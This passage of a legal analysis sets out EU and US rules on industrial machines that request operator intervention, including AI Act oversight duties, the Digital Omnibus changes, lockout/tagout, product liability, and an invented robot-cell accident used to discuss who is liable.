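Legislators try to prevent many of these hazards by imposing duties on the companies that design, sell and use machines. The main European rules on machine design apply to manufacturers, while American workplace rules apply to employers. Legal texts are good evidence of what companies owe the person who answers a call, but not of whether companies comply or whether operators can do what the rules assume.

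### When the Machinery Regulation applies

The central European text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A corrigendum of July 2023 changed the original date of 14 January, which some secondary sources still give. The consolidated version of 29 May 2026 includes this correction, but it has no legal force of its own and predates an important amendment of July 2026.

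The older Machinery Directive remains in force until January 2027, and dealers may go on selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under it. Many factories will therefore run machines built to the old rules for years. An old machine comes under the new rules if someone changes it in a way the manufacturer did not plan and the change creates a hazard that requires new guards or similar protection. Whoever makes the change must then have the machine assessed again. This applies to software as well as hardware, so a company that adds a learning controller to a ten-year-old robot cell could take on a manufacturer's duties.

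The regulation covers equipment with at least one moving part, such as a conveyor, a robot or a pump, but not a plain storage tank. It defines an "operator" as anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine, including a technician who comes to clear a jam.

### Calls, stops and restarts

Annex III sets out the detailed requirements and puts protective measures in a fixed order. The manufacturer must first design hazards out, then guard against those that remain, and only then warn users and ask for training. A designer who could have removed a hazard may not rely on an operator's alertness instead.

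Annex III also requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene, and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. They must try to prevent blockages and, where one is still likely, explain how to clear it safely and supply the tools when appropriate. An inspector could use these rules to ask why trays fall off a yoghurt line every seven minutes, but the regulation sets no maximum number of stops.

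A machine that runs unsupervised must give a sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people. This is the regulation's closest equivalent to a general duty to call for help, and it does not cover faults that only spoil the product. Operators must be able to check at any time that the warning device works. Such a check might have revealed the disabled gas alarm at Toledo. The information a machine provides must not overload the operator, but the regulation sets no threshold like the alarm standards' ten alarms in ten minutes.

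Several rules address the "unexpected start" that injured workers in the Swedish studies. After a stop, a machine may normally restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself, but only if this creates no hazard. A packaging line that resumes as soon as its sensor is clear is therefore lawful only if nobody's hand can still be inside it. Manufacturers must also fit switches that isolate the machine from its energy sources, and the switches must be lockable if reconnection could endanger anyone.

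Most machines need an emergency stop, which must work in every operating mode and not create additional risks. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup, so a manufacturer cannot fit one instead of a guard.

### Machines that learn

In the recitals of its regulation, the European Union explains that newer machines depend less on operators and can learn new actions, which it calls "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must include in their risk assessments the changes in behaviour that they can foresee at the time of sale. Even while it learns, the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person near a robot arm, an independent body must take part in the assessment.

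Some of the rules on ergonomics resemble the views of psychologists who study automation. Designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which Bainbridge thought impossible to sustain beyond about half an hour. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, much as Endsley recommends. The rules require manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress to "the minimum possible", which is hard for an inspector to measure.

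The regulation also requires that software performing safety functions in a self-evolving machine be able to record data about its safety-related decisions. This data must be kept for one year. A separate log, kept for five years, covers safety software versions and data "in relation to an intervention". Elsewhere the regulation uses "intervention" for changes to software, so the log probably does not have to include an operator clearing a jam. Both records serve only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives injured workers and researchers no right to see them.

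### What the supervisor of a driverless machine must see

The closest equivalent to a car's request to intervene is in the rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts. These machines must perform their essential safety functions without constant human involvement. Where relevant, they must also have a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor them remotely without watching all the time.

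- **What the supervisor must see:** a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and whether it is safely positioned in its working area.
- **When the machine must alert the supervisor:** when an unforeseen or dangerous situation exists or is about to arise, and the supervisor needs to intervene.
- **What the supervisor may do remotely:** stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

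If this function is not active, the machine must be unable to operate.

The duty to alert is ambitious because it requires machines to detect situations their designers did not foresee. The robot failure detector built by Podolinsky and colleagues caught only about a quarter of failures in time on new tasks. A manufacturer can make a forklift report a blocked path or a lost position, but cannot promise an alert for every problem. Under Annex III, when the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

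The short list of remote actions prevents a distant supervisor from overriding the machine's own protection. It also limits how much the supervisor can help. If a pallet has fallen across the forklift's route, the supervisor can park the forklift somewhere safe, but somebody may still have to move the pallet in person.

The supervisor may use the remote controls only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and while the protective devices work. This condition looks like a drafting mistake because, read literally, it would block a remote stop as soon as the camera failed, when a supervisor might well want one. The machine's own safety functions would still have to protect people nearby.

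The rules differ for machinery that a person drives by remote control, which must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if the machine receives no confirming signal within a specified time. The regulation does not set that time, so the manufacturer has to choose it.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. In the amended text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

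- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of the requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act concern what an operator needs to override a system well. The article does not require the system to ask for help, so the operator may have to notice the trouble without a request. The stop button suits a conveyor better than a reactor, because a reactor's designer must first work out what a safe state would be.

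The provider may leave some oversight measures to the "deployer", which in a factory is the plant company. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, and tell workers before introducing the system at their workplace. The requirement of authority addresses a problem seen at Yokkaichi, where operators who could have switched off the AI controller telephoned to ask whether they were allowed to.

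### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The high-risk rules apply in full to products in Section A, but only a few of the Act's articles, mainly those on classification, testing and the amendment of other laws, apply to high-risk systems in Section B products.

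The Commission must instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

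Article 26, which requires the plant company to give overseers training and authority, is not on the list, so the Commission is not instructed to carry that duty over. General EU workplace law still requires employers to train workers to use their equipment safely, but it has no specific rule about authority over an AI system.

The high-risk rules may affect few machines at first. AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the machine belongs to a category that requires outside assessment. This applies even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following recognised standards. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules would not cover the camera that sorts yoghurt trays, but they would probably cover a learned system that stops a robot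 when a person approaches.

Companies that use AI must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although the Omnibus softened this duty. Oddly, under the new arrangement, a literal reading of the duty covers people who work with the tray camera but not those who depend on the high-risk robot system, because the duty isn't among the articles that apply to Section B products.

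Control rooms can fall under different rules from factory floors. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, still lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The Act itself names the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Articles 14 and 26 apply directly to these systems from 2 December 2027, so an operator at a power station could benefit from the oversight rules eight months before the machinery version must apply to a worker beside a robot.

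### Simplification and the trade unions' objection

The change is meant to spare manufacturers from having to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same machine. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects that they will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Businesses in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies, told the British government that dealing with several regimes was their main concern. In its memorandum, included in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the government concludes that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk test.

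That finding weakens both sides' case, because if few machines qualify, the move endangers few workers for now and saves few manufacturers much work. The published evidence for the savings is also thin. The Commission made no separate impact assessment for the Omnibus. Its supporting analysis accompanied the original proposal, which, according to the British memorandum, did not include the amendments to the Machinery Regulation.

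Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows why the AI failed. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that the Omnibus leaves a gap until 2028 that technical standards cannot fill. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but a standard only explains how to meet a legal requirement, and the main AI requirements are not yet in the Machinery Regulation.

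The point about standards is sound, but the gap is smaller than it appears. The AI Act's high-risk rules had never applied to machinery, and the Omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for all products of this kind, including those that stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, moving machinery to Section B adds no further delay. Ståhl and Romani also overstate the difference when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It lacks rules on data governance and bias, but from January 2027 it will require outside assessment and decision records for the kind of learning safety system they describe. They are right that the driver could not count on seeing those records.

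Their strongest argument concerns a missed deadline. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the high-risk rules would have applied automatically in August 2028. Now they will apply only if the Commission finishes its work and nobody objects. Otherwise, workers will have only the existing machinery rules.

Other critics of the Omnibus think it leaves the AI Act too demanding. Raposo (2026), for example, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they mainly buy time. For machinery, the change of regime is more than cosmetic, though how much work it saves will depend on the delegated acts.

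### American rules on reaching into machines

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates how employers protect people who service machines. Its 1989 rule on hazardous energy, usually called lockout/tagout, counts clearing a jam as servicing. Workers who have to bypass a guard or reach into a danger zone must first shut the machine down, disconnect its energy sources, lock them off with a personal lock, release any stored energy and check that the machine cannot start. The employer must make sure that workers follow this procedure, while European machinery law requires the manufacturer to supply a lockable switch.

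The lockout requirement has an exception for minor tasks during normal production that are routine, repetitive and integral to it, provided that other measures protect the worker effectively. Employers want this exception because frequent lockouts take up so much production time. If a full lockout took three minutes, the dairy packaging machine that stops every 4.5 minutes would lose more than five hours of an eight-hour shift to its 107 stops. The bottling machine that stops twice in three shifts would lose six minutes in total, and its rare jams would be harder to call routine. Frequent calls can therefore qualify for the quicker method, and the safety of that method depends heavily on how well the alternative protection works.

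### American rules on dangerous processes

OSHA's 1992 rule on process safety management covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Companies must analyse the hazards of each process, including human factors, and review the analysis at least every five years. Their written procedures must give the safe operating limits, the consequences of operating outside them and how to correct a deviation. The procedures must also specify when an emergency shutdown is required and assign it to qualified operators, so that they carry it out in a "safe and timely manner".

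These duties cover the right subjects but leave the specifics to the company. The Toledo refinery, for example, had no written limit for shutting down its crude tower. A regulator could check each unit for such a limit, but a general rule cannot set the limits, because a pressure that is safe in one tower may be dangerous in another.

Refresher training is due at least every three years. By the formula that Bridges and colleagues use, an operator who practised an alarm response only every three years would be almost twice as likely to fail as one who practised it yearly.

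### The 2025 robot safety standard

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers the complete installation, including guards and other machines. The new edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people and adds cybersecurity requirements. A standard is not binding by itself, but contracts and laws can make it so.

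Much of ISO 10218 protects a person who has to enter the robot's space. During manual work inside a cell, the robot may normally move at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the person holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it in panic stops the robot. Restarting automatic operation requires a deliberate action from outside the guarded area.

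Robot safety engineers calculate response times, but mostly for the machine. ISO 13855, a companion standard to ISO 10218, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes half a second to stop, the sensor that detects the person must be at least 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for reach and other factors. ISO 10218 has no similar calculation for how long a person needs to understand why a robot has called for help.

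### Time budgets, limits on calls and fallbacks

None of these rules sets a minimum time for an operator to answer a call, or a maximum number of calls per operator. Fallback requirements are more common, but they usually concern specific failures rather than unanswered requests.

| Rule | Minimum time to respond | Limit on calls per operator | Required fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, general | No figure | No figure; need for intervention must be "limited" | Control, power or network failure must not create a hazard |
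| Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | None | None, and no limit on machines per supervisor | Machine performs its own safety functions |
| Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled mobile machines | Manufacturer sets the signal timeout | None | Automatic stop |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None | None | A stop that a person can trigger |
| US lockout/tagout | None | None | Machine stays locked off during the work |
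| US process safety | "Timely", without a figure | None | Company defines when to shut down |
| ISO 10218 | None for answering a call | None | Robot stops when a safeguard triggers |

The Machinery Regulation includes the idea of a time budget in one place. If the person starting a machine cannot see whether anyone is in danger, and the machine cannot detect this itself, the machine must give a warning before it starts. Anyone nearby must then have time to get away or prevent the start. The regulation gives no figure for this time, but a machine that moved immediately after the warning would break the rule.

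Legislators can also set a minimum time for the person to respond. UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule for cars, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds after a transition demand (the car's request to take over) before the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself. Cars on a motorway are similar enough for one minimum to make sense. In a plant, a gas-fired heater may leave the operator less than ten seconds and a storage sphere more than an hour, so a universal minimum would be either dangerously long for the heater or too short to be useful for the sphere.

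A better rule would require the manufacturer to state the time budget and the fallback for each safety-critical call. A machine's instructions must already explain what to do after a breakdown, so this would add little paperwork. A company running a plant could then add up the calls from all its machines and see whether one person could answer them. At present, 20 robots can each comply with the law even if their combined calls keep one operator busy 90% of the time.

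### Can people do what oversight rules expect?

Critics usually object that oversight duties assign people a task they cannot perform. Bainbridge's argument applies to Article 14, which relies on a person to detect anomalies in a system that may run well for months. Telling this person about automation bias may not cure it, since many participants in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues trusted the alarm too much even though they knew exactly how reliable it was. If oversight fails in this way, the law has added a person to blame more than a protection layer, though liability is a separate question.

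Defenders of the rules can reply that the law does more than put a person beside a machine. Article 14 requires a usable interface, and Article 26 requires training, authority and support. The Machinery Regulation goes further by requiring that foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations, so manufacturers must assume that the operator will sometimes miss the call. The requirement to design hazards out first also makes the operator's alertness a last resort.

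This reply is convincing for a robot cell or a conveyor, where an automatic stop can protect people whatever the operator does. It is weaker for processes that need a correct human decision within minutes, because there the law requires good conditions for oversight but no proof that oversight works. A company could provide a clear screen, a training course and a stop button without measuring whether its operators diagnose the fault in time.

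The American Nuclear Society's rules on validating operators' response times show what such proof could look like. Requiring a similar test for every packaging machine would be expensive, but it would be reasonable where a missed call could kill someone. The AI Act already requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively". The Commission could make that requirement measurable for machinery in the delegated acts by requiring manufacturers to test safety-critical calls on operators who are busy with other work and do not know when the call will come.

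## Who is liable when an intervention fails

Liability rules determine who pays after an accident and whether anyone faces prosecution. Liability for a failed intervention is hard to assign to one party, because somebody designed the request, somebody else decided how many machines the operator would watch, and the operator acted late, wrongly or not at all. It also depends on who was hurt, since an employee, a visitor and the operator can have quite different claims after the same accident.

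### A late answer in a robot cell

Suppose a food company buys a robot cell that stacks crates on pallets, and the cell goes into service in March 2027. A manufacturer supplies the robot and its software. A system integrator, a firm that combines machines from several makers into one installation, adds the conveyor, the fence and a light curtain. The light curtain is a row of beams that stops the robot when something interrupts them.

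One evening a crate slips in a robot's gripper. The robot stops and sends a request to intervene. If nobody answers within 60 seconds, it tries the lift again. The operator, who looks after 20 cells, is handling two other calls and doesn't answer for 90 seconds. Meanwhile, a colleague reaches in to straighten the crate through the opening where pallets leave. The integrator had set the light curtain to ignore interruptions while a pallet stands in that opening, so the robot retries the lift after 60 seconds and crushes the colleague's hand.

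The manufacturer chose the retry, the integrator disabled the light curtain at the wrong moment, the plant company assigned one operator to 20 cells, and the operator took 90 seconds. If any one of these had not happened, the colleague might not have been hurt.

### The claim against the manufacturer and the integrator

The colleague's most promising claim is under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable even if no one was careless. The colleague still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

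The integrator counts as the manufacturer of the cell, and the robot maker as the manufacturer of a component. If the robot itself is defective, the colleague can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves. The robot maker is not liable if it proves that the defect lay in the integrator's design of the cell. A plant company can also become a manufacturer by building a cell for its own use or by substantially modifying one without the original maker's consent.

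Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs inside the robot or as a cloud service. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software under its control, such as an update that introduced the retry. A manufacturer that designs a machine that can learn unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

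A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the recitals mention a machinery user who loses concentration. The integrator therefore cannot simply reply that nobody should have reached into the cell, or that a warning label told people not to. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside this one. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company supplying 20 cells with a shared control panel should have expected two or three calls to arrive at once.

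The operator's delay does not reduce what the manufacturer or integrator owes the colleague, because a third party's act or omission is no defence when the product is also defective. But if the operator had been injured instead, a court could reduce the compensation for any of their own negligence that contributed to the accident.

The directive provides compensation only to individuals. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing for builders of automated warehouses, gives the example of shelving that collapses because of faulty loading software. The firm says personal injury is the main concern in such cases because the law does not cover damage to property used for business. The food company would have to claim for its broken crates and lost production under its contracts or ordinary negligence law.

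### Proof and the call log

The colleague knows that the arm moved, but not why. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the retry settings and test reports. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present complicated material in an understandable form.

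The court must presume that the cell was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose.
- The cell broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury.

The safety rule could decide the invented case, because the retry plainly violated the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous automatic restarts. The court must also presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that kind of defect, and a crushed hand is a typical injury from an unexpected start.

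If a neural network judged that the crate was secure, for example, the colleague might be unable to prove a defect even after disclosure. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the colleague need only show that a defect was likely, and the defendant may rebut every presumption. Taylor Wessing calls this a reversal of the burden of proof, but the directive's recitals describe it as a way of avoiding one.

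The colleague may still have trouble getting evidence, for two reasons. First, the disclosure rule applies to the defendant, but the plant company probably holds the record of when each call arrived and when the operator answered. If the colleague sues only the integrator, access to that record depends on national procedure. Second, the colleague has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires a learning system's record of its safety decisions to be kept for only one year. A company could therefore lawfully delete the most useful evidence before the claim arrives. However, if the machine never had the logging that the law requires, that failure leads to a presumption of defectiveness.

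### National law and the abandoned AI directive

Member states have to bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service from that day. The original text said "after 9 December", but a corrigendum made the start a day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has none of the new presumptions and does not settle whether software is a product. Claims over robots already in factories will therefore fall under the old rules for years.

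Many countries are late. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany has since finished. The Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). On 4 December, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill.

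A delay in passing the national law matters because a directive binds states rather than private companies. In a country that has not yet passed this law, the colleague would have to sue under the existing national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

The national laws may also differ in ways that affect robot cases. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would help a claimant faced with an opaque system. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, since it generally forbids stricter or weaker national rules. Countries can, however, choose whether manufacturers may avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany generally allows this defence, while Finland does not.

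The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have given people suing for negligence, rather than over a defective product, access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims against a plant company for using AI carelessly therefore depend on national negligence law. The withdrawal matters less for failed interventions than for other AI accidents, because the proposal was not meant to cover harm from a human decision that AI had only informed.

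### The plant company and workers' compensation

The plant company's staffing decision may be the most blameworthy of the four, yet in many countries the colleague cannot sue the company. In Germany, for example, employers pay for statutory accident insurance, which covers treatment, rehabilitation and part of lost earnings regardless of fault. In return, an injured employee can sue the employer or a fellow worker only in narrow cases, chiefly when the injury was intentional. The insurance pays nothing for pain and suffering, so the colleague still has a reason to seek compensation from the manufacturer. The insurer can recover its costs from the manufacturer, and from an employer or co-worker who was grossly negligent.

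In England, by contrast, an employee can sue the employer for an unsafe system of work or for a colleague's negligence, and the employer must carry insurance for such claims.

US law is closer to Germany's. Workers' compensation, run mostly by the states, pays without proof of fault and normally bars a suit against the employer. The injured worker may still sue the machine's maker. In some states, the jury may assign part of the fault to the immune employer. If the jury assigned 40% to the food company for giving one operator 20 cells, the colleague would recover only 60% of the damages from the manufacturer and integrator.

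Under the EU directive, the plant company's fault would not normally reduce the colleague's claim. But in other workplace injury cases, German courts have reduced an outsider's liability by the protected employer's share, and it is uncertain whether they may do so under the directive.

If the robot injured a visitor on a factory tour instead of an employee, the visitor could normally sue the plant company directly. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) describes how some national laws presume that an employer is responsible for an employee's actions unless it proves that it chose and managed the employee with care. A company that gave one person 20 cells would struggle to prove that it managed that person with care.

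### The operator and criminal negligence

In Germany, the operator has little to fear from a civil claim by the colleague, and operators in any country have little money to pay one. Criminal law is a more personal threat, because insurance cannot relieve the operator of a prison sentence.

Negligence in criminal law usually means failing to take the care a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, when the harm was foreseeable and avoidable. Countries differ on how serious the failure must be. German prosecutors can charge someone with negligent bodily injury after an ordinary lapse. The English offence of gross negligence manslaughter requires a death and an exceptionally bad breach of duty. Employees in England also commit an offence if they fail to take reasonable care for others at work, even if nobody is hurt.

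The operator who answered late could argue that a careful person could not have answered three calls at once. The call log could support this defence by showing when each call arrived and how long it took. The defence might fail if the operator had been chatting, or had accepted the job knowing they were too tired to do it. German lawyers treat taking on a task one cannot perform safely as a fault in itself. The same reasoning can apply to a manager who assigned the 20 cells after operators had complained about missed calls.

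In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, a paper mainly about self-driving cars, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) argue that anyone who lets a learning robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control. If foreseeability alone were enough for negligence, almost every deployment could be negligent. They would limit criminal liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk, because robots also benefit society.

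Applied to a request to intervene, that principle suggests judging the operator by what the request allowed them to do. An operator who is free and receives a clear request has a strong duty to respond, much stronger than that of a busy operator who receives a vague one. Costantini, Genna and Parisi's argument that design shapes human behaviour has a practical legal use here, because a court would have to examine the screen as well as the operator.

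In many countries, prosecutors can also charge the company. After the Texas City explosion, a BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to an environmental crime and agreed to pay a $50 million fine. Companies cannot be convicted of crimes under German law, but they can be fined when managers neglect their duties.

### Three changes to the facts

**The request was unclear.** The operator answers in time, but the panel shows only "Cell 3: confirm to continue". It doesn't mention that a crate has slipped or that a hand-sized gap is open. The operator confirms, and the arm moves. The defect in this case is in how the machine presents information, which courts must consider under the directive. Whoever designed the message is in a weak position, and a line in the manual telling operators to inspect the cell first would probably not protect them from liability. It would be hard to blame the operator unless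 the plant company had trained everyone to look before confirming.

**The operator overrode a correct stop.** The robot stops because it has detected a person. Nine of its last ten detections were false, so the operator forces a restart from the control room without looking. The colleague can argue that a cell is defective if it raises so many false alarms and permits a blind restart. This is plausible, since participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments also learned to ignore alarms that were usually false. The argument is weaker if the override requires a key and a visit to the cell, and the operator bypassed both requirements. The operator faces the greatest risk of liability in this version, having deliberately taken a step that a glance at a camera would have prevented.

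**Nobody was on duty.** In this case, the plant company runs the cell overnight to meet an order, although the instructions require an operator, and the arm injures a cleaner who reaches in. The company made the decisive choice by running the cell without an operator, and its insurer might recover costs from it for gross negligence. The manufacturer and integrator could also be liable, because a missed call is foreseeable and they designed a fallback that moves the arm when nobody answers. An absent operator is at fault only if they were supposed to be there.

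The table summarises how strong each case would be under German-style rules. These are judgements about an invented accident, and a small change in the facts could reverse them.

| Version | Manufacturer and integrator | Plant company | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late answer | Strong claim: unsafe retry and disabled light curtain | Employee cannot sue; insurer can if the staffing was grossly negligent | Weak case if busy with other calls |
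| Unclear request | Strong claim: confusing message | Depends on training | Weak case |
| Wrong override | Depends on false alarms and how easy the override was | Depends on whether it tolerated blind restarts | Strongest case of the four |
| Nobody on duty | Good claim: the fallback moves the arm | Strongest case of the four | None, unless the operator left without permission |

### Few court decisions

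Very few published court decisions concern industrial requests to intervene, and the best-known cases are American suits against robot suppliers. In 1979, an automated storage system at a Ford casting plant in Michigan was giving wrong counts of the parts on its racks. Robert Williams climbed in to fetch parts, and a robotic vehicle struck him from behind and killed him. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million against the system's maker, Litton Industries. The case is one of the closest precedents because Williams was doing a job that the automation could not finish, but a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

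In *Jones v. W + M Automation* (2006), a New York appeals court considered a robotic loading system that had injured a worker at a General Motors plant. The court rejected the claims against companies that had supplied components for the system, because the components were not themselves defective and General Motors had put the system together. The invented case raises the same issue about the integrator, except that the integrator is an outside firm the colleague can sue.

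Workers' compensation keeps many disputes about staffing and training out of court, and companies often settle the rest. The EU directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments on product liability, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, which will help researchers but won't cover settlements. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts a delay before courts clarify the new rules, because they apply only to new products.

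### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This blame can shield the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, poor information or a sudden handover contributed to the crew's mistakes, and early accounts focused on human error.

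In a more recent example, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. American accident investigators found that the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before, too late for anyone to take over. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case does not fit Elish's idea perfectly, because the driver was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alert and had been looking at a phone. But investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency, and no one was convicted for those failings.

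In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for imagined crashes in which a person and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to intervene. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The case of the late operator is of this second kind, since the robot tried an unsafe lift and the operator failed to stop it. Because the participants were judging imagined crashes, the results support Elish's account of public opinion better than any claim about what judges do.

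A good reply to Elish is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found some support for this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants in simulated flight tasks over-relied on automation less often when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Removing all personal responsibility could therefore make operators less careful.

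The participants in the experiment had the time and information to check. Holding busy operators accountable does not give them more time, and fear of blame could make them answer three calls hastily instead of one properly. It makes sense to hold operators responsible for choices they control, such as restarting a robot without looking, but not for delays caused by the staffing plan.

### Splitting the cost between producer and supervisor

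Economists look for the liability rule that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Buiten and colleagues argue that autonomous systems shift control from owners and users to producers, which may justify shifting liability the same way. They also note that it may be unclear when a supervisor should override an AI system. Legislators sometimes impose strict liability on a person who supervises something unpredictable, such as an animal, because they assume that the supervisor can reduce the risk. That assumption fits a plant company, which can hire staff or stop a line, but it hardly fits the operator with 20 cells.

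The invented case shows how the split can matter. Suppose an injury costs €200,000, and the cell has a 1% chance of causing one each year without further precautions. The manufacturer could add a sensor that checks for people before every retry. The plant company could hire more staff to answer calls.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of injury | Expected injury cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
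| None | €0 | 1% | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Sensor | €500 | 0.3% | €600 | €1,100 |
| Extra staff | €900 | 0.4% | €800 | €1,700 |
| Both | €1,400 | 0.1% | €200 | €1,600 |

The sensor alone is the cheapest solution, but each company compares the cost of its own precaution with its share of the savings. The sensor costs €500 and saves €1,400 in injury costs, so the manufacturer adds it only if it bears more than about 36% of the loss. Extra staff cost €900 and save €1,200, so the plant company hires them only if it bears more than 75% of the loss.

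The manufacturer installs the sensor if it bears all or half of the loss. If the plant company bears the whole loss, it hires staff, which is better than no precaution but costs €600 a year more than the sensor. A split of 30% to the manufacturer and 70% to the plant company is the worst of these, because neither company acts and the total cost stays at €2,000. Dividing liability in proportion to blame may seem fair but still give each party too little reason to prevent the accident.

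The companies could avoid this result by contract. A buyer who understood the risk would pay €500 more for a cell with the sensor. But many buyers cannot judge how a learning system will behave, and a plant company whose insurance premium hardly changes after an accident has little reason to find out. A negligence rule could also work if courts held the manufacturer liable for omitting the sensor, but judges would need to know the costs and probabilities that are assumed here.

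On these figures, the manufacturer's precaution is better because a sensor suits a robot cell. If only a person can diagnose the fault, extra staff might be worth more than any sensor, and the plant company should then bear more of the loss. Making the operator pay would achieve little in either case, because the operator cannot redesign the robot or hire a colleague.

### Could factories borrow the transition-demand rule?

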